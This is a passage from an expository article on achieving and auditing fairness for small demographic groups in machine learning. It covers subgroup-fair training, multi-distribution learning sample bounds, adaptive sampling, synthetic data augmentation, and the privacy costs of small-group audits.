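
In tests on US Census data with eight protected attributes and a δ of 10%, the limit was far above the true disparity. Without the extra term, the estimate was reasonably close on average. Simple shrinkage did badly with 2,000 records because the prior almost completely determined its estimates, whatever the true disparity. In artificial data with ten attributes, however, the estimate based on marginal groups was close to zero because differences between the combinations averaged out within each attribute.

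### Training on larger sets of groups

Training can draw on other groups' data by reducing disparities in larger sets of groups. DRAF, the method from *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, protects groups defined by one attribute, groups defined by two, and any full combination of attributes above a minimum share of the data. A second model, the discriminator, predicts a weighted mix of memberships in all these sets from the classifier's scores. Training adjusts the discriminator and the weights to make this prediction as accurate as possible, then adjusts the classifier to make the prediction less accurate. Because one discriminator covers all the sets, increasing the number of attribute combinations from 16 to 16,384 lengthened training by only 27%.

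The researchers tested DRAF on sparse data by cutting the five smallest groups in the Adult dataset from between 192 and 964 members each to between 46 and 60. DRAF kept an advantage over other methods, mainly at strict fairness levels. But the subgroup fairness score weighted each group by its size, and each of the five made up only about 0.1% of the data, so its weighted value could not exceed about 0.001 however the classifier treated its members.

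On Communities and Crime, where almost every combination is tiny, the minimum share was 1%, so all but five combinations were protected only as parts of larger sets. This helps a small group if the classifier treats the rest of the set similarly. If the disparity is unique to the small group, the larger set can meet the requirement while the disparity remains. This is consistent with the earlier finding that DRAF did not reliably help small groups on new data.

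### Recruiting more members

Borrowing data from other groups adds no new information about the small group. Random sampling adds it slowly, since finding 400 members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population takes a sample of about 400,000 people. An organisation that can recruit directly from the group needs to recruit only 400 people.

Multi-distribution learning is the theory of training with this kind of choice. The learner can request examples from any of k groups and looks for a classifier whose highest group error rate is within ε of the lowest possible, as in minimax fairness. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an algorithm that needs a total of about

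(d + k) / ε²

examples, where d is the VC dimension of the available classifiers. The best known methods that decide in advance how many examples to take from each group need about dk/ε². With 50 groups, a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of 5 percentage points, the two formulas give 60,000 and 2 million examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Of the 60,000, about 40,000 go towards learning a classifier from all the groups together. The other 20,000, or 400 per group, correspond to checking how well it works for each group.

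The saving depends on choosing each batch of examples after seeing the results of the previous one. This is impractical if every batch requires a new survey, and Zhang and colleagues' algorithm would need about 1,600 batches in this example. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) reduces the number to about √k, or seven for 50 groups, with a sample of nearly the same size.

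If some classifier is perfect for every group, even three batches reduce the sample in the same example from about 100,000 to 15,000. The learner first takes a few examples from every group, then samples mainly from the groups where its classifier still fails.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that borrowing cannot replace a group's own data. They study what should be the ideal case for it, in which the same rule is best for every group and the labels contain some random errors. Any method still needs at least about

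d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. In the example with 50 groups, that is 2,000 to learn the rule and another 20,000, again 400 per group, to establish that it works in each one. Without label errors, 3,000 examples would be enough in total. The researchers prove that testing every group separately is the best possible strategy for this kind of check, so even groups that really are alike need their own data for a guarantee.

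Other methods concentrate a limited number of samples on the groups that currently do worst. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) builds a training set by favouring groups whose error rates could plausibly be the highest. It therefore keeps sampling a group with few records until there is evidence that the classifier serves that group well. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) uses a simpler rule, taking one example from the worst-performing group at each training step. If the examples come from an existing dataset, a group of ten supplies the same ten people repeatedly, which gives them more influence on the classifier but adds no information.

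Both approaches can also keep sampling from a group that more data cannot help. In the earlier fraud-check example, no classifier can have an error rate below 40% for the older minority, so both approaches would keep adding samples from that group to no benefit. A new feature that separates the group's truly positive members from its truly negative ones would help more than additional records.

### Generating synthetic records

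If a group has no more members to recruit, a developer can generate artificial records that resemble the real ones. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, explain why this can help. If a classifier does not see which of two groups a person belongs to, and one group dominates the training data, the classifier mainly follows that group's pattern, however large the dataset. It is then too strict for members of the smaller group if they are more likely to be truly positive than members of the larger group with the same features. Under certain conditions, the resulting gap in true positive rates grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share of the training data exceeds half.

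Ma and colleagues prove that adding synthetic records until every combination of group and label is equally common can narrow this gap, if the records are realistic enough. Exact balance is not always the best compromise between fairness and accuracy, so they also propose a method that chooses how many records to add for each combination by testing each option on real data and requiring a minimum level of accuracy.

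Realistic records are hard to generate for the smallest groups. The Adult dataset contains nine young Black women who earned more than $50,000. It also contains 22,856 older white men, at least 11,428 of whom must fall on the same side of that income line. Fully balancing the eight groups at both income levels would therefore require more than 11,000 artificial high earners modelled on nine real women. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) identifies sampling error in small groups as one reason synthetic data can be less faithful for some groups than for others.

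Synthetic data is another way to borrow strength, because a generator can also learn from other groups. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), classifiers trained first on synthetic X-rays improved for all eight combinations of sex and age in each of four datasets. The researchers measured how reliably a classifier ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and age was smallest with synthetic training on three of the four datasets. For combinations of sex and race or ethnicity in one dataset, however, all the groups improved but the gap was 0.149 both with and without synthetic data.

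Synthetic records cannot replace real ones in an audit. An auditor who counted 11,000 synthetic high earners as real people would calculate a standard error of about half a percentage point for the rate at which a classifier recognises them. The standard error based on the nine real women can be as high as 17 points. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that analysing synthetic data as if they were real produces bias and severely miscalibrated confidence intervals.

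### The cost to privacy

Synthetic data can also expose the people whose records they are modelled on. A generator trained on few examples of a group may produce near-copies of them, which can let an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the original data. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, such attacks succeed mainly where a generator has overfitted in this way, which happens disproportionately in under-represented groups.

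Ordinary audits carry a similar risk. If an auditor reports that a lender approved none of the five applicants from a group, anyone who knows that a particular person was one of the five learns that the lender rejected that person. Recruiting more members makes such a result less revealing, but it requires more people to disclose their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation to an organisation they may have reason to distrust.

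Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what an attacker can learn, but the noise harms small groups most. With the standard method for counts and a privacy parameter of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, whatever the size of the group. That is about 16% of the count for the nine high-earning young Black women in Adult, and less than 0.01% for the 22,856 older white men.
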